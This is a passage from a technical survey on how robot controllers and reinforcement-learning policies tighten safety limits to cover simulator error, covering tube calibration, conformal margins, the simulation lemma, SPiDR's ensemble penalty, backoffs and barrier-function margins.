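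Another option is to skip the state error and measure the gap in the safety score itself, such as the smallest distance to an obstacle during a run. Akella, Ubellacker and Ames (2022), in *Test and Evaluation of Quadrupedal Walking Gaits through Sim2Real Gap Quantification*, use the inequality

worst real score ≥ worst simulated score − largest difference between the two scores.

The largest difference can then be used directly as a safety margin. If the difference is 0.1 m of clearance, the simulated robot must keep 0.1 m more distance than the real one needs. To find the largest difference with few hardware runs, the researchers use Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the tests so far and picks the next test where the difference could still be largest. They applied this to the walking gait of a Unitree A1 quadruped in several environments. The method needs no tube,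 but the margin holds only for the controller and task tested. The scores are also averages over random disturbances, and the search relies on the score difference varying smoothly from one test to the next.

### Telling model error from sensor noise

Akella and colleagues could read the robot's true state. With noisy sensors, a mismatch between prediction and measurement may come from the model or from the sensor, and the two call for different margins. Benders and colleagues estimate both from a flight log. Given the commands u and the measurements y, their program looks for the state x̂, the disturbance ŵ and the sensor noise η̂ that

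minimise ∫ (‖ŵ‖²_Q + ‖η̂‖²_R) dt, subject to dx̂/dt = f(x̂, u) + ŵ and y = x̂ + η̂.

The program finds the smallest errors that can explain the log. The weights Q and R set how heavily each kind of error counts. A whole log is too long to fit at once, so the program fits a short window that slides along the log, a technique called moving-horizon estimation. It keeps the estimates from the middle of each window, where they are most accurate. It then computes new weights from the spread of these estimates and fits the log again.

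The output is a box that contains every estimated disturbance, with one range for each of the quadrotor's 12 state variables. The centre of the box is a bias that the engineer can add to the model as a correction. The margin then has to cover only the remaining half-width. For example, if a model overestimated thrust by 5 to 7%, a correction of 6% would leave an error of at most 1%, whereas a procedure that recorded only the largest error would allow for all 7%.

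The fit is ambiguous because disturbance and noise can each explain the same measurements. Depending on the starting weights, the program attributes nearly all the error to one or the other. Benders and colleagues get around this by assuming that the noise limits are known, for instance from the sensors' datasheets. *Tube-Based Robust Data-Driven Predictive Control for Linear Time-Invariant Systems* (Wang and Angeli, 2026) computes tube margins from noisy data without fitting a model, but it also has to assume a known noise bound.

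To collect data, Benders and colleagues flew a quadrotor in Gazebo, a physics simulator, along circles and figures of eight in both directions. On the circles it flew at nearly 1.9 m/s, close to its limit of 2 m/s. The first estimates of the disturbance limits were often wrong by a factor of 100. After two rounds of fitting, most were close to the true values.

The researchers stopped after two rounds because the disturbance limits were most accurate then, on average, even though further rounds kept making the log more probable under the fitted model. They could measure this accuracy because a simulator supplies the true disturbances. On hardware, an engineer would see only the rising likelihood and couldn't tell from it that they should stop at two.

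An optimisation program then computed the feedback law, the tube constants and the margins from the boxes. The researchers called the resulting tightening "overly conservative". One likely reason is that the program guards against every corner of the disturbance box, where all 12 components take their extreme values at once. If the components rarely reach their extremes together, such disturbances hardly ever occur.

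They therefore kept the feedback law and measured the tube constants directly, which produced the values they used in the flight past the obstacle:

- For the contraction rate ρ, they let the controller track a 10-second reference and recorded how far the estimated state strayed from it. They then tried a grid of values for ρ, fitted the tightest tube for each and kept the value with the smallest tightening (12.5 per second).
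- For the disturbance term w̄, they compared one-step predictions with the estimated states over 144 s of flight, at 100 comparisons a second (0.0337).

The entire calculation, including the first fit, took about an hour on a laptop.

Recalibration changes what the tube guarantees. The original constants follow from a proof, provided that the disturbance and noise boxes are right, whereas the new ones only summarize the logs. The roughly 14,400 comparisons for w̄ would give excellent coverage under the scenario formula if they were independent, but consecutive moments of one flight are not. Benders and colleagues argue instead that the calibration flights were more aggressive than the flights their planner produces, so the logged errors should be relatively large. This is a sensible engineering argument, but it doesn't give a probability that the bounds hold.

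### A gap that varies with state and command

If a single bound describes the model error, the robot's safety margin must cover the worst error everywhere. A car whose model errs by 10 cm in fast turns and 1 cm on slow straights would have to keep 10 cm of extra clearance while parking. *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap, 2026) replaces the single bound with a function γ(x, u) of the state and input, so that the margin can shrink where the model is accurate.

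They compare a simple mathematical model f with a physics simulator f̂ that includes random sensor and actuator errors. For each state variable i, the gap function must satisfy

|E[f̂ᵢ(x, u)] − fᵢ(x, u)| ≤ γᵢ(x, u)

for every state and command, where E averages over the simulator's randomness. Checking every state is impossible, so they spread sample states through the state space until every state lies within a distance ε of a sample. At each sample, and for each of a finite set of commands, they run the simulator many times and average the results. A linear program then fits the lowest function p(x, u), a weighted sum of simple terms, that stays above all the measured differences plus an allowance δ₁. The final gap function is

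γ(x, u) = p(x, u) + Lε + δ₂.

The term Lε covers the states between samples. L is a Lipschitz constant, a limit on how fast the quantities in the comparison can change from one state to the next. If the gap can change by at most 0.1 m per metre of travel and no state is more than ε = 0.05 m from a sample, the term adds 0.005 m. Denser sampling shrinks the term, but the number of samples needed rises steeply with the number of state variables. Halving ε takes about eight times as many samples for a wheeled robot with three state variables and about 4,096 times as many for a quadrotor with 12.

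The allowances δ₁ and δ₂ cover the error of averaging over a finite number of runs. Chebyshev's inequality, which bounds how often an average strays from its expected value, links the first one to a failure probability:

β₁ ≥ V/(δ₁² n),

where V bounds the variance of the simulator's output and n is the number of runs per sample. The corresponding formula for δ₂ has 2V in place of V. Halving an allowance at the same failure probability requires four times as many runs.

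In the main example, a TurtleBot (a small wheeled robot) moves through a simulated 4 m by 4 m area with obstacles. The gap function for its x-position is 0.112 m plus 0.00081 times the commanded speed. Because the speed never exceeds 1 m/s, the function varies by less than 1%, and the margin is almost the same everywhere. A varying gap may help on robots whose gap depends more on speed, but this example does not show it.

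The published constants are also inconsistent. With V = 0.007, δ₁ = 0.01 and 1,000 runs per sample, the formula gives a failure probability of 0.07 for the x-position, not the reported 0.0028. The three terms of the gap function add up to about 0.022 m, not the published 0.112 m. The proof also applies Chebyshev's inequality to each sampled state and command separately, but the gap function requires the resulting bound to hold at all of them at once. The reported overall guarantee of 95.95% is therefore doubtful, even though the controller completed all 1,000 simulated test runs without a collision.

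Two limits would remain even with corrected numbers. The inequality bounds the average next state, so the guarantee covers the average trajectory, not each individual run. The comparison is also between two computer models, because the test systems, the TurtleBot and a pendulum, were run in the physics simulators Gazebo and PyBullet. For a physical robot, an engineer would also have to measure the gap between simulator and hardware and add it to γ. Sangeerth and colleagues leave measurements on real systems to future work.

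### Conformal calibration

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that turns past errors into a bound on the next one. An engineer collects n errors, sorts them from smallest to largest, and takes the one at position

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉,

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. The next error is no larger than this with probability at least 1 − α. For 100 errors and α = 0.1, the bound is the 91st smallest. The argument rests on symmetry. If the new error comes from the same source as the old ones, it is equally likely to land at any of the n + 1 places in the combined ranking. This condition, exchangeability, is the only assumption.

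Conformal prediction needs fewer samples than the scenario formula because it guarantees coverage only on average. The largest of 19 errors is a conformal bound at the 95% level, where the probability is averaged over all the calibration sets the engineer might have drawn. The scenario formula needs 59 samples to cover 95% of errors with 95% confidence, which means that at least 95% of those calibration sets must give a bound with that coverage.

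In *Robustness without Wrinkles*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2026) used the method on two physical KUKA robot arms that handled rope and cloth. They applied 100 random commands and compared each predicted next state with the state their cameras measured, so the errors include camera noise as well as model error. They used the conformal bound on these errors as the disturbance bound of a tube, and added an allowance from the camera's specifications for the distance between the measured and true states.

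A tube needs the bound to hold at every step of the plan. Li and colleagues divide the permitted failure probability δ equally among the T steps, so each step must meet the level 1 − δ/T. A ten-step plan with δ = 0.1 therefore requires 99% per step, and with 100 samples the bound is the largest sampled error. An eleven-step plan would require the 101st-smallest error, but there are only 100, so the bound becomes infinite. In general, the engineer needs at least T/δ − 1 samples, or 399 for a 20-step plan with δ = 0.05.

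In the experiment, however, Li and colleagues set the bound to a rounded 0.03 m, which covered 87% of the calibration errors. The arms lifted the rope over an obstacle and folded a cloth, so the margin was adequate in these demonstrations, but 87% per step is too low for the theorem to give a useful guarantee over a plan of more than a few steps. The calibration errors also may not be exchangeable with the errors during execution, because the calibration commands were random, while the planner optimises its commands and may favour situations in which the model predicts a safer outcome than the real one.

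### Errors over a whole run

An engineer can measure how far the robot strays from its predicted trajectory over an entire run, instead of bounding the error at one step and working out the rest. *Conformal Constraint Tightening for Chance-Constrained Motion Planning with Unknown Dynamics* (Natraj, Sinopoli and Kantaros, 2026) gives each planning problem (a start, a goal and a set of obstacles) one score, the largest distance between the predicted and true trajectories at any time during the run. A conformal bound q on this score covers all steps at once, so the failure probability doesn't have to be divided among them. The planner then enlarges every obstacle by q and shrinks the goal region by q.

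Tightening the constraints changes the plans, and the new plans may have larger errors than the ones in the calibration data. Natraj and colleagues therefore define the score as the worst deviation over all plans that solve the problem in the model. The score covers the new plans because any plan that satisfies the tightened limits also satisfies the original ones. Nobody can run every plan that solves the problem, so they run ten per problem, which makes the guarantee approximate.

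The method was calibrated on 100 random problems and tested on another 100, for two simulated systems. One was a car that drove 5 to 20% slower than its model predicted, and the other was a quadrotor moving in a vertical plane, with random disturbances and a neural network model. In every case, the share of runs that stayed within q of the prediction exceeded the target. Without tightening, the quadrotor reached the goal safely in about 55% of runs. With tightening, that share rose from about 80% at a target of 30% to 100% at a target of 90%.

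These success rates count only the problems for which the planner found a plan, and it found fewer as the target rose. The car example shows why the margin can be large. The car's heading matches the model exactly, so a car that is 20% too slow falls short by 20% of its straight-line distance from the start. Every goal lies at least 15 units from the start and has a radius of 5, so every successful plan covers at least 10 units and errs by at least 2, which shrinks the goal region to a radius of 3 or less. An engineer who noticed the constant slowdown could correct the model, as Benders and colleagues do with their bias term, and would need hardly any margin. The deviation also builds up because the plans run without feedback.

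A single margin q must cover the errors at the end of a plan, so it is larger than the first steps need. Using a separate margin for each prediction step avoids this. To calibrate the margin for step j, the engineer starts the model from a recorded state, runs it for j steps on its own predictions, and compares the result with the recording at that step. Repeating this from many starting points gives a set of errors for each j, and conformal prediction turns each set into a margin.

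Such margins can be smaller than those from a one-step bound because they reflect how errors combine in practice. The cart with feedback has a worst-case error of 0.04 m, which it approaches only if every disturbance pushes the same way at full strength. If the disturbances are independent and evenly spread between −0.02 and 0.02 m, the cart stays within about 0.025 m of its plan in 95% of runs, and a margin calibrated on late steps would be near that value. If the disturbances all push the same way, the recorded errors are larger, and so is the margin.

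*End-to-End Differentiable Predictive Control* (Xu, Zhi and colleagues, 2026) used step-by-step calibration for the heating of a simulated house. The model is a neural network that takes recent history as input. At each step most of that history passes unchanged into the next state, so an old error does not shrink in the usual norms. A bound propagated through the Lipschitz constant would therefore grow at least in proportion to the number of steps, and could soon leave the planner with no permitted temperatures.

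With the calibrated margins, two learned controllers stopped violating the temperature limits in a stress test, and a conventional MPC controller had 99.4% fewer violations. At long horizons, though, even the calibrated margins could become wider than the permitted range. Better multi-step predictions reduced this problem.

Setting each step's margin at the 90% level does not guarantee 90% for the whole plan, because each step has its own chance of failure. Xu and colleagues therefore test the finished controller on fresh data. They measure how often the one step it actually carries out stays within the original limits, then use Hoeffding's inequality to subtract an allowance for the finite number of tests. If all of 100 tests succeed, this gives a lower bound of 88% on the success rate at 95% confidence. The scenario formula, which is tighter when there are no failures, gives 97%.

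The size of the margin also depends on how the model was trained. Xu and colleagues trained one of the two learned controllers together with its model, and the other with a model they had already trained and frozen. Joint training cut the average margin at the first prediction step by 31% and raised the median certified probability across many training settings from 0 to 0.814.

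## How much stricter must the cost limit be when a policy is trained in simulation?

A policy trained in a CMDP has no planned trajectory for a tube to surround. Its guarantee covers only the expected total cost, so the developer has to convert the simulator's error at each step into an error in that total.

Robot learning usually discounts the total, so that a cost t steps ahead counts γᵗ times its value:

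C(π) = E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …].

The discount factor γ is slightly below 1. With γ = 0.99, the weights add up to 1/(1 − γ) = 100. This sum is called the effective horizon because the discounted total behaves much like a plain total over 100 steps. If the cost per step is at most 1, the total cannot exceed 100, and a cost limit of 10 lets the robot violate the constraint roughly a tenth of the time.

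### From an error per step to an error in the total

Let V(s) be the policy's expected future cost on the real robot, starting from state s. Now imagine a run that follows the simulator for its first k steps and the real dynamics after that. With k = 0 this is a real run, with expected cost C(π). As k grows, it turns into a simulated run, with expected cost Ĉ(π). Raising k by one replaces a single real step with a simulated one, and the expected cost changes only because the two steps may lead to different states. Adding up all these changes gives

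C(π) − Ĉ(π) = Σₖ γᵏ⁺¹ E[V(real next state) − V(simulated next state)],

where both next states follow from the same simulated state and command.

The total variation distance ε measures how much probability the simulator assigns to the wrong next states. If the simulated robot always stays upright and the real one falls in one step out of 1,000, then ε = 0.001. Since V lies between 0 and c_max/(1 − γ), where c_max is the largest cost of a step, misplacing a share ε of the probability changes the expected V by at most εc_max/(1 − γ). The weights γᵏ⁺¹ add up to γ/(1 − γ). Therefore

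C(π) ≤ Ĉ(π) + γεc_max/(1 − γ)².

Reinforcement learning researchers call this bound the simulation lemma. Its last term, the safety margin, grows in proportion to the mismatch but roughly with the square of the effective horizon, because an error can happen at any step and its consequences can last for the rest of the run.

For a mismatch of ε = 0.001, with γ = 0.99 and c_max = 1, the margin is 0.99 × 0.001/0.01² = 9.9. If the real limit is 10, the developer has to train against a limit of 0.1. With a mismatch of 0.002, the margin is 19.8, which exceeds the real limit, so no simulated limit is strict enough.

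The problem also arises in the benchmarks with 1,000-step episodes and a cost limit of 25. Without discounting, the same argument gives a margin of ε × 1,000 × 999/2, so a mismatch of one step in 20,000 requires a margin of about 25, which is the entire limit.

### Why the bound is so loose

Part of the looseness comes from the formula itself. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, point out that the usual proof counts some probability more than once, as if a run that has already gone wrong could go wrong again. For ε = 0.02 the formula gives a margin of 198, although the total cost cannot exceed 100. They track the probability that the real and simulated runs still agree after t steps, which is at least (1 − ε)ᵗ, and arrive at

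C(π) − Ĉ(π) ≤ c_max [1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − ε))].

This lowers the margin from 198 to 66, but it helps much less when the mismatch is small. For ε = 0.001, the margin falls from 9.9 to 9.0. For ε = 0.002, it falls from 19.8 to 16.5, which is still more than the entire limit of 10.

No formula that uses only ε, γ and c_max can improve on this one, because Lobel and Parr construct a pair of two-state systems that differ by exactly this amount. In a version of their example that uses costs, the simulated robot never falls. The real robot falls with probability 0.001 at each step, then stays down and incurs a cost of 1 at every step from then on. The simulated cost is 0 and the real cost is 9.0.

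Few robots would need a margin this large, because the example assumes an error that always increases cost and does permanent damage. If the robot could always get up within ten steps, a fall would add at most 10 to its future cost instead of up to 100, and the margin would shrink to 99 × 0.001 × 10 ≈ 1.

Total variation also doesn't account for how far apart two states are. Suppose a deterministic simulator places the robot 1 mm away from where it really ends up. All of the simulator's probability is then on the wrong state, so ε = 1, and even the improved formula gives a margin of 99 out of a possible 100.

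As and colleagues avoid this in SPiDR by using the Wasserstein distance D, the average distance one would have to move the predicted probability to match the real distribution. For the simulator that is always off by 1 mm, D is 1 mm. Their bound is

C(π) ≤ Ĉ(π) + γL/(1 − γ) × E[D(s, a)],

where L limits how much the expected future cost V can change per unit of distance. If L is 10 per metre, the 1 mm error needs a margin of 99 × 10 × 0.001 ≈ 1.

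This bound averages over the states the policy visits and the commands it gives in simulation, weighted by the discount. A policy that stays where the simulator is accurate therefore needs a smaller margin than one that goes where the simulator is inaccurate, but a single lowered limit gives both the same margin.

### SPiDR's penalty

Nobody can calculate D(s, a) without data from the real robot. SPiDR replaces it with the disagreement among randomized simulators. Given a state and a command, n simulators each predict the next state, and the disagreement is the sum of the variances of its components:

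v(s, a) = Σⱼ Var(s′₁ⱼ, …, s′ₙⱼ),

where s′ᵢⱼ is component j of the state that simulator i predicts.

For example, four simulators might predict that a gently braking cart will be at 0.49, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.51 m. The variance is 0.00005 m². If the cart brakes hard on a dusty floor and the predictions are 0.46, 0.48, 0.52 and 0.54 m, the variance is 0.001 m², twenty times as large.

Training then works as follows:

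1. The program draws a batch of simulators at random, as in ordinary domain randomization, plus an ensemble of n further simulators for each one.
2. At every step the policy chooses a command, and the simulator in charge of the run returns the next state, the reward r and the cost c.
3. The ensemble starts from the same state with the same command, and the program computes v from its predictions.
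4. The program stores c + λv in place of c. The run continues from the state in step 2, and the ensemble's predictions play no further part.
5. Any algorithm for CMDPs trains the policy on the stored runs, with the original limit d.

This method differs from domain randomization only in its ensemble and changed cost, so a developer can keep the rest of the training software. The extra simulation takes little time on a graphics processor. In three simulated walking and running tasks, ensembles of eight or more kept the cost within its limit, and ensembles of up to 32 added little to the training time.

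Because expectations add up, the penalty lowers the cost limit from d to d − λU(π), where the policy's accumulated uncertainty is now discounted:

U(π) = E[v(s₀, a₀) + γv(s₁, a₁) + γ²v(s₂, a₂) + …].

With d = 10, λ = 50 and γ = 0.99, a cart that always brakes gently (v = 0.00005 at every step) accumulates U = 0.005 and must meet a limit of 9.75. A cart that always brakes hard on dust accumulates U = 0.1 and must meet a limit of 5. The policy can therefore reduce the tightening by changing how it drives.

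As and colleagues mapped v for a simulated cart that swings up a pole. The simulators' results differed more when the motor pushed harder. For any given push, they differed most when the pole was nearly upright, where a small difference determines which way it falls.

### What the guarantee assumes

One of SPiDR's two theorems concerns an ideal penalty that is at least γL/(1 − γ) times the largest distance between reality and any of the randomized simulators. By the bound above, any policy that meets the cost limit in simulation with this penalty also meets the limit on the real robot.

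The other theorem connects the ideal penalty to the variance that the program can compute. With high probability,

D_max ≤ C₁v + C₂η + √(C₃/n) + C₄/n,

where D_max is the largest distance for a given state and command, and η limits how far reality and each simulator can be from the average of the simulators. The last two terms shrink as the ensemble grows. The term C₂η does not, because a larger ensemble of wrong simulators is still wrong.

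The theorems rest on several assumptions, and some of them are demanding:

- V must change gradually with the state. A cost that jumps from 0 to 1 at a boundary generally breaks this condition, and the costs in both of the hardware experiments jump.
- The real robot must behave much like the average simulator. The measure of closeness, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, becomes infinite if the real robot can reach a next state that no simulator considers possible. This rules out many of the errors that all the simulators share.
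- The simulators must disagree by some minimum amount everywhere. The bound needs a distance, while v is a squared distance, and converting one into the other means dividing by this minimum. If the simulators nearly agree, C₁ becomes enormous.
- The state must stay within a bounded region, and some policy must be able to meet the penalized limit.

The constants also grow with the number of states, which is infinite for a robot whose joint angles vary continuously.

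A large enough λ can cover the leftover terms because v never falls below a minimum. But calculating that λ requires L and η, and η measures the unknown sim-to-real gap. The theory therefore shows that a safe λ exists under these assumptions but does not give its value. On their conference poster, As and colleagues call the disagreement "a good heuristic", which seems right. Tangri and Calliess add that the guarantee applies to the training procedure, not to the individual policy it produces. Their method, Dejavu, tests each policy against data from the real system.

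In practice, As and colleagues choose λ by first recording the typical size of v during training. They then train policies for a range of λ values that make λv about as large as the largest cost of a single step. Finally, they run the most cautious policy on the robot and lower λ until the measured cost comes close to the limit.

The starting value of λ is deliberately large. If λv averaged 1 per step with γ = 0.99, the penalty would add up to 100, so the policy has to learn behaviour with much less disagreement. Only the first run on hardware is "zero-shot", meaning it uses no real data, because later values of λ are tuned on the robot. The safety of that first run depends on the developer's judgement that the starting λ is large enough.

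Researchers can check the penalty directly when they train a policy in one simulator and test it in another. For six tasks, As and colleagues compared the accumulated penalty λU(π) with the difference between training cost and test cost. The penalty was larger on all six, though only barely for a walking humanoid.

### The trials on a race car and a quadruped

The race car had to reach a goal without hitting any of three obstacles or leaving a rectangular arena. Hitting an obstacle incurred a cost equal to the car's kinetic energy at that moment, and each step outside the arena incurred a cost of 1. A motion-capture system tracked the car. The simulators used a simple car model that leaves out the interaction between tyres and ground, and their random parameters included throttle strength.

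In its five trials on the car, SPiDR stayed within the cost limit that domain randomization exceeded. It also earned more reward on this task because its slower policies stopped in time, while the policies from domain randomization often drove too fast and overshot the goal.

The result is a little surprising, because simulated tyres don't slide at any throttle strength. The simulators' predictions may differ most at high speed, which is also when real tyres slip, so penalizing those differences would also reduce errors caused by slipping. Randomizing more did not have this effect. When As and colleagues widened the throttle range from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9 in a simulated version of the task, policies trained with domain randomization still broke the limit.

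They also tried the simpler remedy on the real car, lowering the cost limit in simulation to 7.5 and then to 0. Both reduced the real cost, but neither brought it within the limit. The test at 0 is weaker evidence against this remedy than it seems, because the training algorithm never found a policy that met that limit even in simulation. Algorithms for CMDPs often struggle when the limit is 0. A developer who lowers the limit far enough to cover a large sim-to-real gap may therefore run into this problem before reaching a safe policy.

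The Unitree Go1 quadruped had to follow commands for forward speed, sideways speed and turning. Legs that swing too far can hit each other, so a step incurred a cost of 1 if any joint angle exceeded 75% of its limit. This threshold already includes a margin, so a robot can exceed the cost limit without hitting anything. Each policy trained for about an hour on one graphics card and then ran ten trials on the robot, with the same command sequences for every policy.

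SPiDR met the cost limit on this robot too, and it lost about as much reward in the move to hardware as domain randomization did. When As and colleagues repeated the comparison with PPO instead of SAC as the learning algorithm, the outcome was the same, so the result is not specific to SAC.

A third method, RAMU, also aims at safety under model error, but it trains in a single simulator and uses pessimistic estimates of reward and cost. It followed the commands in 12 ± 4.8% of trials and fell in the rest, while SPiDR completed every trial without falling. This comparison favors SPiDR because RAMU ran with its default settings and without domain randomization. As and colleagues suspect that this is the main reason it fell. Comparing SPiDR with plain domain randomization is more informative because they differ only in the penalty.

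These trials are among the few hardware tests of a margin on expected cost, though they cover only one task per machine.

### Backoffs tuned by simulation

SPiDR limits the average cost, whereas process engineers usually want a high probability that a whole production run stays within every limit. They tighten the limits on the state itself by margins called backoffs, which they calculate from simulated runs of the finished controller.

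In *Chance Constrained Policy Optimization for Process Control and Optimization*, Petsagkourakis, Orson Sandoval and colleagues (2020) tighten each limit g(s) ≤ 0 by a backoff b and search for the smallest b that is large enough. They first train a policy with b = 0 and simulate it many times. The initial backoff at each time step is a high percentile of g minus its average across these runs. If a temperature averages 780 K and its 99th percentile is 795 K, the initial backoff is 15 K, which lowers the average enough to keep most of the spread below the limit.

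This first guess is rarely right, because retraining against the new limits changes the policy. So the program multiplies each limit's backoffs by an adjustable factor, retrains the policy, simulates it again and measures how often a whole run stays within every limit. It then chooses the next factors by Bayesian optimisation. Each round starts from the previous policy to save time. The examples needed no more than 13 rounds.

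A finite number of simulations can make a policy look safer than it is. The program therefore compares the target with a lower confidence bound on the success rate instead of the measured rate. For a target of 99% at 99% confidence, a policy may fail in at most two of 1,000 simulated runs, although a policy with a true failure rate of 1% would fail in ten on average. Strictly, the confidence level applies to a policy chosen before the test, so a developer who has tried a dozen backoffs should check the selected policy on fresh simulations.

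The test case was a simulated bioreactor in which algae produce a blue pigment, with limits on the nitrate concentration and on the ratio of pigment to biomass. In one version, the equations were known but three parameters varied by about 10%. Backoffs raised the share of runs that respected both limits from 51% to 100%, rounded to the nearest percent, and lowered the final pigment concentration from 0.167 to 0.163. In the other version, the controller had only a statistical model fitted to eight runs. Backoffs raised the share of safe runs from 24% to 97%, against a target of 95%, and lowered the concentration by about 11%, from 0.171 to 0.153.

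Retraining for every backoff takes a lot of computation. Pan and colleagues avoid it by training two kinds of network. One predicts the future reward of each command, and the other predicts the worst violation the command will lead to at any later time, so the controller can act while the violation is still preventable. The controller picks the command with the highest predicted reward among those whose predicted violation plus the backoff b is at most zero. Changing b changes the choice of command without retraining either network, and a root-finding method adjusts b until the simulated success rate matches the target.

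An ordinary nonlinear MPC controller with no backoff broke a limit in 53% of runs of the first process and 66% of the second, as one would expect of a planner that lets its average prediction reach the limit.

A formula can replace the search, but it tends to give a larger backoff than necessary. *Safe Chance Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Batch Process Control* (2021) starts from Cantelli's inequality, which holds for every probability distribution with a given mean and variance. Keeping the chance of a violation below 5% then requires a backoff of √(0.95/0.05) ≈ 4.4 standard deviations, whereas about 1.6 would be enough for a normal distribution. The method therefore multiplies the backoff by a factor between 0 and 1, tuned in simulation. This improves performance but loses the inequality's guarantee.

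All of these success rates were measured in simulation, not on a real reactor. The backoff covers the real reactor if its parameters lie within the simulated range and the equations are right. If the equations omit a reaction, none of the 1,000 runs include it, so the backoff doesn't account for it. Compared with plain domain randomization, backoffs protect against the bad cases in the simulated range rather than the average case, but they don't protect against cases outside that range.

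### Tightening against learning error

Other theoretical work proves that a slightly stricter limit can eliminate violations caused by a different error, which comes from learning with limited data. A policy learned this way has a true cost close to the limit d, but possibly above it. If the algorithm uses the limit d − κ instead, and the policy's true cost exceeds that limit by at most κ, the true cost stays within d.

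In *Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Approach*, Bai, Bedi and colleagues (2021) prove that training with a tightened cost limit can take relatively few samples. Their algorithm finds a policy whose reward is within ε of the best and whose expected cost respects the original limit, and the number of samples it needs grows roughly as 1/ε². The best earlier method with zero violation needed about 1/ε⁵. Halving the permitted loss of reward therefore takes about four times as many samples instead of 32 times. *Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Conservative Natural Policy* (2022) extends the same tightening to policies with adjustable parameters, such as neural networks.

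These results concern the policy at the end of training. A robot that learns on the job also needs to be safe along the way. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, show that this is possible if the developer already has one policy whose cost c⁰ is strictly below the limit. The robot runs this policy until it has enough data to consider others. From then on it considers only policies that meet the limit under a pessimistic cost,

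ĉ(s, a) + (1 + H|S|) √(Z/N(s, a)),

where ĉ is the average cost observed so far, H is the number of steps in an episode, |S| is the number of states, N counts how often the robot has tried command a in state s at that step of an episode, and Z is a logarithmic factor. With high probability, the expected cost of every policy the robot runs is within the limit. A single episode can still exceed it.

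The second term has the same form as SPiDR's penalty, an amount added to the cost to account for uncertainty. Unlike SPiDR's penalty, which uses no real data, it shrinks as the robot gathers real data, halving whenever N quadruples. However, the theoretical constants are far too large for a robot. With 100 states and ten-step episodes, the factor 1 + H|S| is 1,001, and the robot would have to try a command more than a million times in a given state before the penalty fell below 1, the largest possible cost of a step. If the known policy's cost c⁰ is only just below the limit d, the robot also has little room to explore. The bound on the reward it loses while learning grows in proportion to 1/(d − c⁰).

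If the developer knows c⁰ but not a policy that achieves it, Liu and colleagues lower the limit by a margin that shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√k after k episodes. The total violation then stays below a fixed bound however long the robot learns. This total lets safe episodes offset unsafe ones. *Primal-Dual Representation Learning for Low-Rank Constrained MDPs* (2026) calls such a measure soft and one that adds up only the excesses hard. With a limit of 25, a robot that alternates between policies with expected costs of 20 and 30 has a soft violation of zero, while its hard violation grows by 5 every second episode.

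None of these margins accounts for errors in the simulator. Bai and colleagues assume a program that returns samples from the true dynamics for any state and command, and Liu and colleagues assume that the robot learns in the system where the limit has to hold. If the samples come from a simulator instead, the proofs establish that the simulated cost Ĉ(π) is at most d, but they don't bound the real cost C(π). The margin for simulator mismatch then has to be added to the learning margin κ. With a real limit of 10 and a mismatch of 0.001 per step, the simulation lemma requires a margin of 9.9, which leaves 0.1 for κ. More simulated data can make κ arbitrarily small but doesn't reduce the 9.9.

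## How are joint, speed, force and distance limits tightened at every step?

A limit on expected total cost permits a few bad steps if the average stays low. But one hard knock against a joint's end stop can strip a gear, so limits on joint angles, speeds, forces and distances usually have to hold at every moment. Control engineers write such a limit as

h(x) ≥ 0,

where h is the room left before the robot reaches the limit (−g in the earlier notation). For a cart at position p in front of a wall at 1.00 m, h = 1.00 − p.

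### A margin for errors in the state

Suppose the real state x stays within a distance r of the simulated state x̂ at every moment of a run, and h changes by at most L per unit of state. Then

h(x) ≥ h(x̂) − Lr.

If the simulated robot always keeps h(x̂) ≥ Lr, the real robot always keeps h(x) ≥ 0. Training therefore uses a safe set that is smaller by the safety margin Lr.

The factor L depends on the kind of limit. For a clearance or a joint angle, L is 1, so a cart whose position is off by up to 3 cm needs a margin of 3 cm. If an arm has to keep its hand above a table and the hand is 0.8 m from the shoulder, L is 0.8 m per radian, so an error of 0.01 rad at the shoulder moves the hand by 8 mm.

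For a contact force, L is the stiffness of the contact. When a robot presses on a soft part with a stiffness of 1,500 N/m, a 1 mm error changes the force by 1.5 N. On a steel part with a stiffness of 100,000 N/m, the same error changes the force by 100 N, which could use up the entire force limit.

It is harder to find r. A simulated run and a real run under the same policy drift apart, and r has to cover the largest gap between them at any time, not just the error of one step. A tube gives such a bound for a planned trajectory, and Natraj and colleagues calibrate one from whole runs. For a robot that barely keeps its balance, there may be no useful r, because a small difference between the two runs can grow until the real robot falls and the simulated one does not.

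### A margin for a barrier function

A controller that reads the real state can correct errors before they build up. Its margin then depends on how wrong the model is at each instant. One such controller is a filter based on a control barrier function, which sits between the policy and the motors and limits how fast h may fall:

dh/dt ≥ −αh.

With a decay rate α of 1 per second, a cart 0.5 m from the wall may approach it at up to 0.5 m/s, and a cart 0.1 m away at up to 0.1 m/s, so the cart never reaches the wall. If the policy's command breaks the condition, the filter replaces it with the closest command that satisfies it.

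The filter calculates dh/dt from a model. Let the real velocity differ from the modelled one by at most D, and let h change by at most G per unit of state (for a smooth h, G is the same slope as L). The true dh/dt can then be lower than the calculated one by GD:

dh/dt ≥ −αh − GD.

The right-hand side reaches zero at h = −GD/α, so a robot that starts inside the safe set can end up that far outside it. To prevent this, the engineer applies the filter to h − m instead of h. The true rate then satisfies

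dh/dt ≥ −α(h − m) − GD = −αh + (αm − GD).

With m = GD/α, the bracket is zero and the real robot meets the original condition.

For a cart with G = 1 and D = 0.05 m/s, the margin is 0.05 m at α = 1 per second and 0.10 m at α = 0.5. At the wall, where h = 0, the filter commands a retreat at speed αm, which must be at least 0.05 m/s to cancel the error, so a smaller α requires a larger margin. The formula matches the steady tube size w̄/ρ, with α in place of the feedback rate ρ.

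A very large α would almost eliminate this margin, but two things limit α, and one is braking. A cart moving at speed v when the filter starts to slow it has to decelerate at αv. At 1 m/s, that is 1 m/s² for α = 1 and 10 m/s² for α = 10, which is roughly the most that tyres can manage on dry asphalt.

The other is delay. If the filter acts on a measurement that is τ seconds old, the true h may already be smaller by vτ, where v is the fastest that h can change. The filter then allows an approach that is too fast by αvτ, and dividing by α gives the extra margin:

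m = GD/α + vτ.

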